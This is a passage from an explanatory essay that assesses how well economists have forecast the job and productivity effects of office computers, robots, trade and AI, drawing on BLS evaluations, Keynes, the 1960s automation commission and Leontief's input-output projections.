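# How Well Economists Have Forecast the Effects of Computers, the Internet, Robots and AI

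## The parts of a technology forecast and how to score it

Economists have forecast the effects of new technology on jobs, productivity and growth since at least 1930, when John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment". Later economists forecast the effects of office computers, industrial robots and the internet, and over the past decade or so many have done the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The forecasts range from a single number for national growth to official tables that project employment in hundreds of occupations ten years ahead. The outcomes are now known for the older technologies and partly known for AI.

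Economists making these forecasts tend to expect firms to adopt a new technology slowly and smoothly, and workers who lose a job to a machine to find another. There are respectable historical arguments for both expectations, but either could bias a forecast. An economist who underestimates the speed of adoption will put the effects too low or too late, and one who overestimates workers' chances of finding new jobs will understate the harm to them. Comparing a forecast's headline number with the outcome is not enough to show whether this has happened, because the number depends on a series of separate guesses, any of which can be wrong.

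### From capability to national totals

A technology forecast combines roughly these guesses: what the technology can do; how widely firms and households adopt it and how intensively they use it (economists call this diffusion); how much labor each use saves; how buyers respond when the product gets cheaper or better; where the workers go; and how these effects add up nationally. Forecasters often write down only two or three of these guesses.

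Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, worked through the middle of this chain when personal computers were just entering offices. New equipment raises labor productivity (output per hour worked). A firm would then need fewer hours if it could sell only a fixed amount, but sales are rarely fixed. A firm can cut its price to sell more, and whether it then needs more workers or fewer depends on how strongly sales respond to price (the price elasticity of demand). It can also use the saved time to improve quality. Hunt and Hunt observed that word processors had led many organizations to tolerate fewer typing errors in routine letters, a gain that is hard to measure. Where a firm does need less labor, ordinary quits may shrink the staff quickly enough to avoid dismissals.

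Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs because a machine now does them. It can happen even if no employer lays anyone off. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that automation always lowers labor's share of the value a business adds, but may or may not lower the demand for labor. Reallocation is the movement of workers from shrinking jobs, industries or places to growing ones.

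Forty years after Hunt and Hunt, the economist Yong Suk Lee proposed much the same division for AI. In a position paper on predicting AI's impact on labor, Lee (2026) separates capability, adoption, changes in workflow and aggregate effects, and warns that "capability does not imply adoption". Lee also points out that these stages depend on one another, because firms adopt AI where they expect the largest returns, and a shortage of workers can push them to adopt it. A forecaster therefore cannot safely estimate each stage alone.

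A forecast can get the total right while getting its parts wrong. Suppose a country has one million clerks. A forecaster expects a new program to be able to handle half of their work, 60 percent of offices to use it within ten years, and each use to save a quarter of the time. The predicted saving is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 7.5 percent of clerical hours, equal to the work of 75,000 clerks. Ten years later, the program can handle half the work, but only 30 percent of offices use it, and each use saves half the time. The actual saving is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 7.5 percent. The total is correct because the forecaster's estimate of adoption was double the actual figure and the estimate of time saved per use was half the actual figure. When adoption reaches 60 percent in the following decade, the program saves 15 percent of clerical hours, double what the forecaster's assumptions imply.

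The number of clerks employed also depends on output. If hours per unit of output fall by a share *s* and output grows by a share *g*, employment is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*). With *s* at 7.5 percent, output growth of about 8.1 percent keeps all one million clerks employed. The national effect is smaller. If clerical work takes up a tenth of the country's hours, the saving frees 0.75 percent of all hours. Over ten years, that adds less than 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, which may barely show in the national accounts even though the change is obvious to office workers.

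Errors cancel in real forecasts too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes ten-year employment projections, estimates the future labor force by multiplying the Census Bureau's population forecast by its own forecast of the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In 1989 it projected a labor force of 141.1 million for 2000, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, found that the population forecast was too low and the participation forecast too high. Had BLS used the true population, its participation rates would have produced a labor force 3.8 million too large. Between 1986 and 1994 BLS made five projections for 2000, and the one with the smallest error in the total labor force had the largest error in the participation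 rate.

Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, found that BLS projected the labor force less accurately for men than for women, even though it projected men's participation more accurately. For women, BLS overestimated participation by 2.0 percentage points and the Census Bureau underestimated the population by 3.3 million. These errors largely cancelled out, so the projected female labor force was off by only 400,000. For men, BLS's participation projection was within a tenth of a point, so it did not offset the low population figure, and the projected labor force was about 3 million too small.

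### Productivity, exposure and general-purpose technologies

A forecast about "productivity" can refer to either of two quantities. Labor productivity is output per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital. The BLS handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives the approximate relation between them:

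growth in labor productivity ≈ TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + labor's share × growth in labor composition

Labor composition means the skill and experience of the workforce. Suppose it stays constant, capital earns a third of income, capital per hour grows 3 percent a year and TFP grows 0.5 percent. Labor productivity then grows 1.5 percent a year, and two-thirds of that comes from firms buying more equipment. A forecaster can therefore be right about labor productivity and badly wrong about TFP. TFP is also not a pure measure of technology, since it reflects better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms.

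Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, described general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors, by three properties: many sectors use them, they keep improving, and they make research in the sectors that use them more productive. The third property is the hardest to forecast, because much of the eventual effect comes from inventions that do not exist yet.

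Exposure, at the other end of the chain, is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. In August 2026 BLS sorted 831 occupations into four groups by their relative exposure to AI. Its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that the categories do not forecast employment or wages, or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers. Three of the five measures behind the categories reflect AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier.

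### Forecasts, scenarios and technical potential

A forecast is a claim about what will happen by some date. A scenario is a description of a possible future. Writers often present several together, as the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin did for office automation in the 1980s. A conditional forecast is a claim about what would happen if a stated event occurred, such as rapid progress in AI, and nobody can check it properly unless the event occurs. An estimate of technical potential covers only what machines could do. Hunt and Hunt saw no reason to think that offices would realize the full potential of their equipment, and noted that its vendors had an interest in being optimistic.

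Readers regularly mistake one kind of claim for another. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization. Their estimate was about technical potential, but *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) restates it as a finding that half of US employment "will be automated within the next 20 years".

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS says it does not intend its projections as forecasts. They describe what would happen under stated assumptions, including that technology will progress in line with historical experience. BLS adjusts for new technologies conservatively, where it finds convincing evidence of a change. It still seems fair to score the projections as forecasts, because job seekers use them that way, BLS itself compares them with outcomes, and an audit of technology forecasts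 should test the assumption about technology. That assumption is a prior, meaning what a forecaster believes before seeing evidence about the particular technology. The score should include misses caused by a wrong prior, since those are the most interesting.

### Scoring rules

The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive number means the forecast was too high. Measuring bias requires the sign, which averages of absolute errors discard. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, pointed out another flaw in percentage errors. When a quantity cannot fall below zero, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent, while one that is too high can miss by any amount, so cautious forecasters look better on this measure than they should.

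A forecaster can also be right about the size of a change and wrong about its date. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes an earlier audit of technology forecasts that allowed a timing error of up to 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. An event forecast for ten years ahead could therefore arrive three years early or late. By that rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer-range forecasts.

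Neither error reveals whether the forecast was hard to make. Weather forecasters deal with this by separating accuracy from skill, which the World Meteorological Organization's working group on forecast verification defines as accuracy relative to some reference forecast, such as "no change". In economics the reference, or baseline, is usually a continued trend:

skill = 1 − (absolute error of the forecast ÷ absolute error of the baseline)

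A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Suppose that in 2000 a tenth of firms use some technology, and a forecaster expects 40 percent to use it by 2010. Extending the past trend gives a baseline forecast of 20 percent. In 2010, 35 percent of firms use it. The forecaster's signed error is +5 percentage points, the baseline's is −15, and skill is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. If use then reaches 40 percent in 2012, the forecaster was two years early. If it stays at 35 percent permanently, the forecaster overestimated how many firms would ever use the technology. The 2010 figures are the same in both cases, which is a reason to score a forecast more than once.

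In official figures for 2014–24, forecasting skill varies with the question and the baseline. The first two rows below come from BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* and the next two from its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. The last comes from the Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026), a study of 647 occupations in 36 states by Kyle Fee and Theresa Dunne. The skill scores are calculated from the published errors.

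| What BLS projected for 2024 | BLS's error | Baseline's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm wage and salary jobs | 9.4 million | 20.6 million | 0.54 |
| Federal government jobs | 654,000 | 92,000 | −6.1 |
| Employment shares of 22 occupational groups | 9.6 points | 11.5 points | 0.17 |
| Employment shares of detailed occupations | 19.6 points | 21.1 points | 0.07 |
| Job growth by occupation and state | 28.2 points | 34.7 points | 0.19 |

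The 0.54 makes BLS look better than it should, because almost any sensible forecaster would have beaten the industry baseline. *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that this baseline is a straight line through the ten years before 2014, a period that included the Great Recession. Extended to 2024, the line put construction employment at 3.5 million, when it was actually 8.2 million.

The two occupational rows matter more for technology. BLS projects employment in each occupation by applying staffing ratios, the share of an industry's workers who are in a given occupation, to its industry totals. A machine that takes over clerical work should lower the ratio for clerical occupations. The baseline in the occupational rows assumes that every occupation keeps its share of national employment, and BLS did only slightly better. It got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational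 groups, but it projected average growth of 6.5 percent and actual growth was 12.9 percent.

Checking only the average would have led a reader to pick the worst method in Fee and Dunne's comparison, the trend baseline. Its average projected growth, 8.7 percent, was closer to the actual 8.3 percent than BLS's average was, but its projections for individual occupations had almost no correlation with what happened (0.04).

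### Which forecasts to audit

People remember spectacular failures more than accurate forecasts, such as the BLS projection that wholesale trade would employ 6,151,000 people in 2024, when the actual number was 6,145,000. An audit that starts from famous quotations will therefore usually make forecasters look worse than they were, but occasionally it will make them look better. Kott and Perconti note that in 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's predictions from fifty years earlier as highly accurate, based on anecdotal evidence.

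Kott and Perconti had to drop forecasts that were too vague or gave no clear date, including one they thought prescient, and they rewrote hedged forecasts as definite ones before scoring them. Results can also depend heavily on the field. They cite a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, in which about 80 percent of those on computers and communication proved correct, against less than half in every other field. BLS's evaluation of its 2012–22 projections left out every occupation whose classification code had changed. Agencies revise those codes partly to capture new occupations, so the omissions were probably concentrated where technology was changing work the most. The 2014–24 evaluation included occupations whose codes had changed.

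The following sections give most weight to forecasts published in a regular series, or collected from a defined group of experts, before the outcome was known. They also include famous single forecasts, which often state their reasoning more openly. These illustrate how a forecast goes right or wrong, but they cannot establish how often that happens.

A second difficulty is that some of the best-known forecasters of economic effects were engineers, executives or journalists, not economists. Their forecasts serve only as comparisons, with the forecaster's profession stated, and do not count for or against economists' forecasting habits. Joint work by economists and others is harder to classify. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine-learning researcher, and their 47 percent estimate rests mainly on judgments about what machines can do, the part of a forecast where an economist's training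 helps least.

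## Whether displaced workers find new jobs

Economists who expect displaced workers to find other jobs do not necessarily expect those jobs to be in the same industry or to pay as well. When a machine makes a product cheaper, buyers may buy more of it. If they do not, they have money left to spend on something else, which other people have to make. New technology also creates tasks that did not exist before. Economists call these effects compensation mechanisms, and because of them, many economists who forecast displacement do not forecast lasting unemployment.

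### How one industry's losses become another's jobs

Take an industry whose only cost is labor. Productivity doubles, so each unit costs half as much to make, and competition forces firms to halve the price. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, sales are multiplied by 2^ε. Each unit now needs half the labor, so

new employment = old employment × 2^(ε − 1)

Employment rises by about 41 percent if the elasticity is 1.5, does not change if it is exactly 1, and falls by about 29 percent if it is 0.5. These figures assume that firms pass on the whole saving. If they cut the price by only a quarter, employment falls by 23 percent even at an elasticity of 1.5.

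When the elasticity is 0.5 and the price halves, customers spend 29 percent less on the product. If they spend the savings on things that take as much labor per dollar, other industries hire exactly as many workers as this one sheds. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend 41 percent more on the product, and the growing industry takes its extra workers from the rest of the economy. On these assumptions, the elasticity determines how many people must change industries and in which direction, but it doesn't affect total employment. The optimistic conclusion therefore also requires that total spending not fall and that the displaced workers be able to do the new jobs.

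Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, adds that most work combines several tasks, so a machine that does some of them better can make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The standard example is the bank teller. Cash machines helped cut the number of tellers per US branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Teller employment grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. However, bank deregulation also encouraged new branches, and tellers became a smaller share of all workers. Autor warns against treating the case as typical.

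Autor and Salomons (2017) ran a broader test in *Robocalypse Now*, using data on 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. Employment fell in industries where productivity rose, as it would with inelastic demand, but gains in other industries more than offset the losses. The net effect was only a few percentage points of employment over more than three decades, and population growth mattered far more. The study measured productivity growth from any source, including trade and offshoring, and counted jobs without looking at hours or pay. It therefore supports the usual expectation about the number of jobs, but provides much less evidence about what happens to the people who lose them.

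### Keynes's two forecasts

Keynes made the best-known forecast in this field during a slump, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined technological unemployment as unemployment caused by labor-saving inventions "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", and called it a temporary phase of maladjustment. He didn't say when that phase would end, so nobody can test that forecast. He also predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work.

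Keynes's first forecast, about income growth, has been about right so far. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds that output per person in the United States is on course to reach roughly eight times its 1929 level. Crafts (2021) calculates in *The 15-Hour Week* that British income per person had already passed five times its 1931 level by 2011. Keynes said that the economic problem might be solved within a century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. There were important wars and the population grew substantially, but incomes still rose about as much as he expected.

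Keynes was badly wrong about working hours. The average full-time American workweek fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. The same proportional decline over the next century would have brought it to 32 hours, a reasonable baseline for judging his forecast. The average week was 38.5 hours in 2012, the same as in 1980. If it stays there until 2030, Keynes's forecast of 15 hours will have been 23.5 hours too low and the baseline 6.5 hours too low, giving his forecast a skill score of about −2.6.

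Friedman attributes the end of the decline in working hours to inequality. Real median family income in the United States grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012, and the workweek stopped shrinking at about the time income growth slowed. If Keynes's "standard of life" means the income of the median family, growth at the average rate since 1947 would raise it about three and a half times over a century, just below the range Keynes predicted. Inequality explains the timing better than insatiable wants do, because people presumably had such wants before 1970 too.

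Crafts found that a British man aged 20 in 2011 could expect 58 percent more lifetime hours outside paid work, excluding sleep, than a man of the same age in 1931, and that more than two-thirds of the gain came in retirement. Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week implied that a working man's free waking hours would rise by 52 percent, but they rose by only 20 percent. His forecast looks much more accurate when leisure is measured over a lifetime, but only for men. Married women were moving into paid work over the same period, which Keynes almost certainly did not expect.

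Keynes underestimated how much people would go on working. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people chose to work that little, and the spending of those who worked more is a large part of why displaced workers still had jobs to move into.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

Thirty years later the argument was about unemployment that already existed. The US unemployment rate had been about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War, and it was higher at the peak of each business cycle after that. The structuralists blamed automation, which they thought was leaving behind workers whose skills nobody needed. Others blamed weak demand. Leon Keyserling, who had chaired President Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in 1965 that the structural problem had been grossly exaggerated (quoted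 in Facts and Other Stubborn Things' *Quote of day from Leon Keyserling*, 2012). He also thought the country needed to change what it spent its money on.

The most alarming forecast came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), in a memorandum to President Johnson. Its signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, but also the chemist Linus Pauling and the student activist Tom Hayden, so the memorandum does not represent economists as a profession. The signers argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and income. They attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts, and they expected no significant private job creation in the coming years. They also argued that the official unemployment rate, then about 5.5 percent, understated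 the problem because discouraged workers were leaving the labor force.

Johnson's administration had by then proposed an official inquiry, which became the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Only two of its 14 members, Robert Solow and the chairman, Howard Bowen, were economists. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), attributed unemployment to weak demand. The commission argued that unemployment falls only if output growth exceeds the combined growth of productivity and the labor force, after allowing for any fall in hours. Output had grown 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 but only 2.4 percent from 1953 to 1960. Another 0.4 percentage points a year in the later period would have stopped unemployment from rising.

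The tax cut that Congress passed in early 1964 also gave the commissioners something close to an experiment. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent, and the least educated workers gained the most. During 1965 the unemployment rate of workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while that of college graduates barely moved, from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. If the unemployed had lacked the skills employers wanted, the extra spending should mainly have produced a shortage of educated workers. The Commission compared the labor market to a queue in which employers start with the workers they like best and reach the back only when they need more people. Military spending on Vietnam also increased demand for workers, so the tax cut does not explain the whole fall in unemployment. But either source of demand is evidence against the structuralists, who had argued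 that unskilled workers were unemployable.

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, agreed with the Commission about jobs but expected far more from the machines. He predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a man could do. An essay in The American Interest dates the prediction to 1956, and it also appears in Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. The prediction was wrong counting from either date. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon insisted that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He expected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and saw no reason why people would have trouble spending the money. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) gives these figures as family incomes in 1966 dollars. It also quotes a review in which the economist Robert Heilbroner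 took the opposite view, arguing that demand must eventually reach a ceiling.

The table compares these forecasts with later figures from BLS, the Census Bureau and Friedman.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ad Hoc Committee: no significant private job creation in the coming years | Private payrolls grew by more than 9 million between 1964 and 1969 |
| Ad Hoc Committee: no substantial fall in Black unemployment | The nonwhite rate fell from nearly 10 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969, then rose to about 14 percent in 1975 |
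| Ad Hoc Committee: workers continue to leave the labor force | Participation rose from 58.7 percent in 1964 to 61.2 percent in 1975 and 67.1 percent in 2000 |
| National Commission: 88.7 million people employed in 1975, if unemployment is 3 percent | 85.8 million employed, with unemployment at 8.5 percent |
| National Commission: a slow, irregular decline in hours | The full-time week fell to about 39 hours by 1970, then hardly changed |
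| Simon: average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006 | Roughly $10,000 and $12,000 per family, in 1966 dollars |

The Ad Hoc Committee mistook a slump for a permanent change, but its observation about labor force participation had some basis. The overall rate rose because women entered paid work, which hid a decline among men aged 25 to 54, from about 97 percent in the mid-1960s to 89 percent in 2019. Automation was only one of several possible causes of that decline.

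The Commission's employment projection was only about 3 percent too high, even in the middle of a severe recession. This is weak evidence that displaced workers find new jobs, however, because the Commission had instructed BLS to assume strong demand, and therefore that displaced workers would be reemployed. The commissioners added that if unemployment did creep upward, the fault would lie with public policy and not technology, a claim that almost no outcome could have refuted. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books identified the weak point in December 1966 by asking how the government could keep spending high without driving up wages and prices, a question the Commission had not raised. By 1975 the country had both high unemployment and high inflation. The commissioners were probably right that automation had not caused the unemployment of the 1950s, but they were too confident that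 the government could keep unemployment low by sustaining demand.

Simon overestimated both the machines and income growth, but he was right that mass unemployment would not follow. The mathematician Norbert Wiener also expected a great deal from computers, but in 1949 he predicted that automation would bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair," as Brozen (1966) recalled in *Automation*. The two men disagreed about whether displaced workers would find new jobs in a market economy, and Simon's view held up over the next few decades.

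### Workers and horses

The best argument against taking comfort from this record is in the same December 1966 review, which uses horses as an example. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when there were about twenty million. Their working hours fell and their rations improved. The reviewer imagined a national commission on horses, appointed in 1907, that projected these trends forward and calculated how much extra demand would keep the growing number of horses employed. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over the work. Production kept growing, but horses disappeared from it, and no amount of deficit spending could have kept them employed.

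Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, made the comparison between workers and horses famous in the early 1980s, while he and Faye Duchin were preparing their numerical projections of office automation. He argued that earlier machines had replaced physical work, but computers were replacing mental work, in services as well as factories. Feeding horses less oats, he said, could not have kept them on farms. He expected the politics to be harder with people, since "horses don't vote". The blog Conversable Economist, which quotes both of Leontief's essays from the period, notes that he also claimed US unemployment was ratcheting upward from one business cycle to the next. He wrote this in September 1982, as the rate passed 10 percent. The rate fell to 5.5 percent or lower by the late 1980s and returned to that level repeatedly in later decades. Leontief did better in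 asking who would receive the gains from automation, because income inequality rose a great deal.

One reply to Leontief is that people do more kinds of work than horses did. Autor argues that a machine that takes over some of a person's tasks can raise the value of the others, whereas a tractor left a plow horse with no other tasks to specialize in. People are also customers, and some of them own the machines. The 1966 reviewer had already conceded part of this, remarking that any horses that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered. The reviewer thought the real issue was how a country divides its income between workers and owners, which voters could influence.

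Another reply is that workers have adjusted before. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and the people who left found other things to do. But horses also stayed in work for a time before later machines replaced them. Railways increased the demand for horses for decades, because freight had to be hauled to and from the station. The long record of successful adjustment shows that machines so far have left enough for workers to do, but not that the next one will.

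None of the replies to the horse comparison proves that wages must stay high. The economist David Ricardo changed his mind in 1821 and accepted that machinery could do workers lasting harm. Autor grants that no economic law guarantees every adult a living from "sound mind and good character", and Autor and Salomons say much the same about their own reassuring results. In *The future of work*, published in the same month as Leontief's 1982 essay, Levitan and Johnson correctly predicted that "work is here to stay", but admitted that the belief in continued job growth rested on faith as much as foresight. The horse comparison was wrong as a forecast for the next few decades, but nobody has decisively ruled out the outcome it describes.

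### What happened to the people who lost their jobs

A country can replace every lost job while the people who held the old ones do badly. The 1966 Commission wrote that even in the best circumstances, a displaced worker would probably lose seniority rights and take a lower wage, but it had no good measure of these losses.

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan compared Pennsylvania workers who left shrinking firms in the early and mid-1980s, after at least six years in their jobs, with similar workers who stayed employed. The displaced workers' long-term losses averaged about 25 percent of earnings a year. Pennsylvania's steel towns were an unusually bad place to lose a job at that time, but national data show similar losses. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that men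 who lost established jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the following decades if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

Workers' losses double when they are displaced in bad times, which supports the Commission's emphasis on demand. But workers displaced in good times still lose 1.4 years of earnings, so strong demand is not enough to prevent large losses. These studies cover job loss from every cause, so they do not measure the losses from automation alone, and they provide little evidence about younger workers, who have less to lose. Even so, a forecaster who assumes that workers have adjusted once they find new jobs will leave out a loss of more than a year's pay. Economists had foreseen the direction of this effect by 1966, but they began documenting its size and persistence only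 in the 1990s.

Between 1940 and 1980, Americans moved out of farming and unskilled manual work while professional, managerial and clerical jobs grew. Autor shows that after 1980 professional and managerial jobs grew even faster, but clerical and sales work began to shrink as a share of employment, skilled blue-collar work shrank quickly, and low-paid personal services absorbed more of the workers without a college education. Economists call this job polarization. A machinist or bookkeeper displaced in 1960 could often move to a similar or better job, but in 1990 the jobs that were growing were more likely to require a degree or to pay less.

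Computers are a plausible cause of this pattern, because they are good at tasks that follow explicit rules, and many middle-wage jobs consisted of such tasks. Trade, weaker unions and changes in the minimum wage also had effects in the same years, and Autor cautions against attributing the change to a single cause. Economists mostly recognized polarization after the fact, in research published from about 2003. Simon partly anticipated it in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He expected automation to reduce factory and clerical work by 1985 and a larger share of people to work in face-to-face services, but he did not foresee how poorly many of those services would pay.

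Trade with China was the hardest test of whether displaced workers find new jobs. US imports from China grew rapidly in the 1990s and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. For a furniture worker in North Carolina, losing a job to cheaper imports is much like losing it to a machine, and the standard theory predicted that in either case workers would move to growing industries or other places. But import competition also moves production abroad, which automation does not, so the local losses from trade may be larger.

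David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested the assurance that displaced workers find new jobs in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They compared 722 local US labor markets that faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports. To separate Chinese supply from American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. Chinese import competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In the exposed places, unemployment rose, labor force participation and wages fell, and few people moved away. They concluded in a 2016 review that these effects had lasted for at least a decade. In 2021 they found that employment rates in the exposed places were still lower in 2019, nine years after the surge in imports had leveled off. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots also reduced local employment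 and wages.

In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two coauthors used individual records to study the places exposed to the imports. The number of jobs there more than recovered after 2010, but former factory workers took few of the new ones. Most went to young people who had been below working age when the imports arrived, and to immigrants in their first American job, often in health care, education, shops and restaurants. The older workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. A forecast in 2000 that these places would eventually replace their lost jobs would have been right about the number of jobs, but it would have misled almost all of the factory workers about their own prospects.

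Few economists foresaw any of this. Paul Krugman, who had helped form the profession's view of trade in the 1990s, wrote in 2019 that he and his colleagues had looked at broad groups, such as workers without a college degree, and paid too little attention to particular industries and towns. An example had been available since at least 1966, when the National Commission noted that coal mining employment had fallen 46 percent between 1947 and 1954 and described Appalachia as evidence of the country's failure to cope.

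## Office computers and clerical jobs

Clerical workers made up just under a tenth of American workers in 1940 and about a fifth by 1980. Their number had kept growing through earlier recessions but fell between 1981 and 1982, as word processors and desktop computers began to reach offices. Hunt and Hunt suspected that the recession, the deepest since the 1930s, had caused the decline, but they could not rule out that the new machines had contributed. Leontief was more certain of the machines' effect, writing in a 1983 article quoted by Conversable Economist that word processors were already replacing secretarial staff and that banks were doing more and more of their work electronically.

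### Leontief's model of the economy

Leontief and Duchin (1986), in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, projected US employment to 2000 with an input-output model, which records how much each industry buys from every other. The calculation starts from final demand, which is the purchases of households, governments and foreign buyers, plus business investment. They used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of final demand but assumed more investment in computers.

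The next step is to work out how much each industry must produce. Carmakers need steel, and steelmakers need ore and coal, so a rise in car sales raises output in all of those industries. Let *A* be the table of how much of each product an industry uses per unit of its own output, *f* final demand and *x* total output. Then

*x* = *Ax* + *f*, which gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*

where *I* is the identity matrix. In Leontief and Duchin's version, investment also depends on how fast each industry's output is growing.

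The model's last step turns output into jobs. Suppose banks need ten workers per million dollars of output and three of them are tellers, a staffing ratio of 30 percent. Banks producing $100 billion of output then employ 300,000 tellers. If cash machines let them manage with two tellers per million dollars, they need only 200,000. The model does this calculation for 53 occupations. In *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987) pointed out that the model has no link from lower costs to lower prices and higher sales. Those extra sales can save jobs in an industry that automates.

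Leontief and Duchin ran four scenarios. In S1, no industry automates further after 1980. In S2, firms adopt more computers, robots and electronic office equipment, and in S3 they adopt them faster. All three require more workers than the country was likely to have. S4 therefore keeps S3's mix of demand but reduces the total until the number of jobs matches the available labor force. Hunt and Hunt used S4 when they compared the forecast with others.

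The model runs out of workers because it allows no productivity growth except from computer-based equipment. Most farm work has little use for computers, so in the model, output per farm worker barely rises while demand for food keeps growing, and farm employment increases by 46 percent between 1982 and 1995. BLS later found that farming, forestry and fishing jobs fell by 0.5 percent between 1984 and 1995. Even in S4, total employment grows by 34 percent, compared with 28 percent in BLS's projection for the same years.

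This also makes the clerical forecast hard to interpret. The model assumes that offices get no productivity growth from better management or ordinary equipment, which raises the forecast number of clerks. But its surplus farmhands use up scarce labor, so demand in S4 must fall everywhere to fit them in, and this lowers the forecast. Hunt and Hunt argued that even a straight-line extrapolation of past trends would have been a more realistic baseline, because nobody expected a future in which only computers raised productivity.

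### What word processors would save

The clerical forecast depends heavily on a few assumptions about typing. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor saves 80 percent of typing time and that 70 percent of typists and secretaries would have one by 1990. They also assumed that 24 percent of secretaries type full time and the rest spend a fifth of their time typing. The savings follow directly:

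- Typists: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of their labor.
- Secretaries' time spent typing: 0.24 + (0.76 × 0.2) = 39.2 percent.
- Secretaries: 0.392 × 0.56 = about 22 percent of their labor.

An 80 percent saving means each typist produces five times as much per hour. According to Hunt and Hunt, this figure matches the claims in a 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies that found savings of up to 50 percent, and one that found 20 percent at a research organization. They did not explain why they preferred the most optimistic source. By the same arithmetic, a 50 percent saving would cut secretarial labor by 14 percent, and a 20 percent saving would cut it by 5.5 percent.

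They also assumed that a well-run office would not use the saved time to produce more drafts. Hunt and Hunt found this untenable, since word processors make revisions and form letters so easy that people ask for more of them. An office with one secretary may keep that secretary no matter how much time the machine saves. Many banks and insurers already had the equipment, so they could not gain from it a second time.

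When economic growth and other office equipment are included in the model, clerical employment falls by 1.4 percent between 1982 and 1995. Secretaries decline by 7.2 percent, bank tellers by 18.2 percent and office-machine operators by 72.4 percent, while cashiers increase by 39.4 percent. Total employment grows so much that clerical workers' share of it drops from 16.8 to 12.4 percent.

### The rival forecasts

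BLS expected clerical jobs to grow by 26.5 percent over the same period. Hunt and Hunt attributed 28.1 points to general economic growth and 1.6 points to clerks working in faster-growing industries, and subtracted 3.1 points for falling staffing ratios. The staffing-ratio effect had been slightly positive between 1972 and 1982, and clerical work was the only major occupational group for which BLS expected it to turn negative. BLS was therefore already assuming that computers would reduce the need for clerks, but by far less than Leontief and Duchin did.

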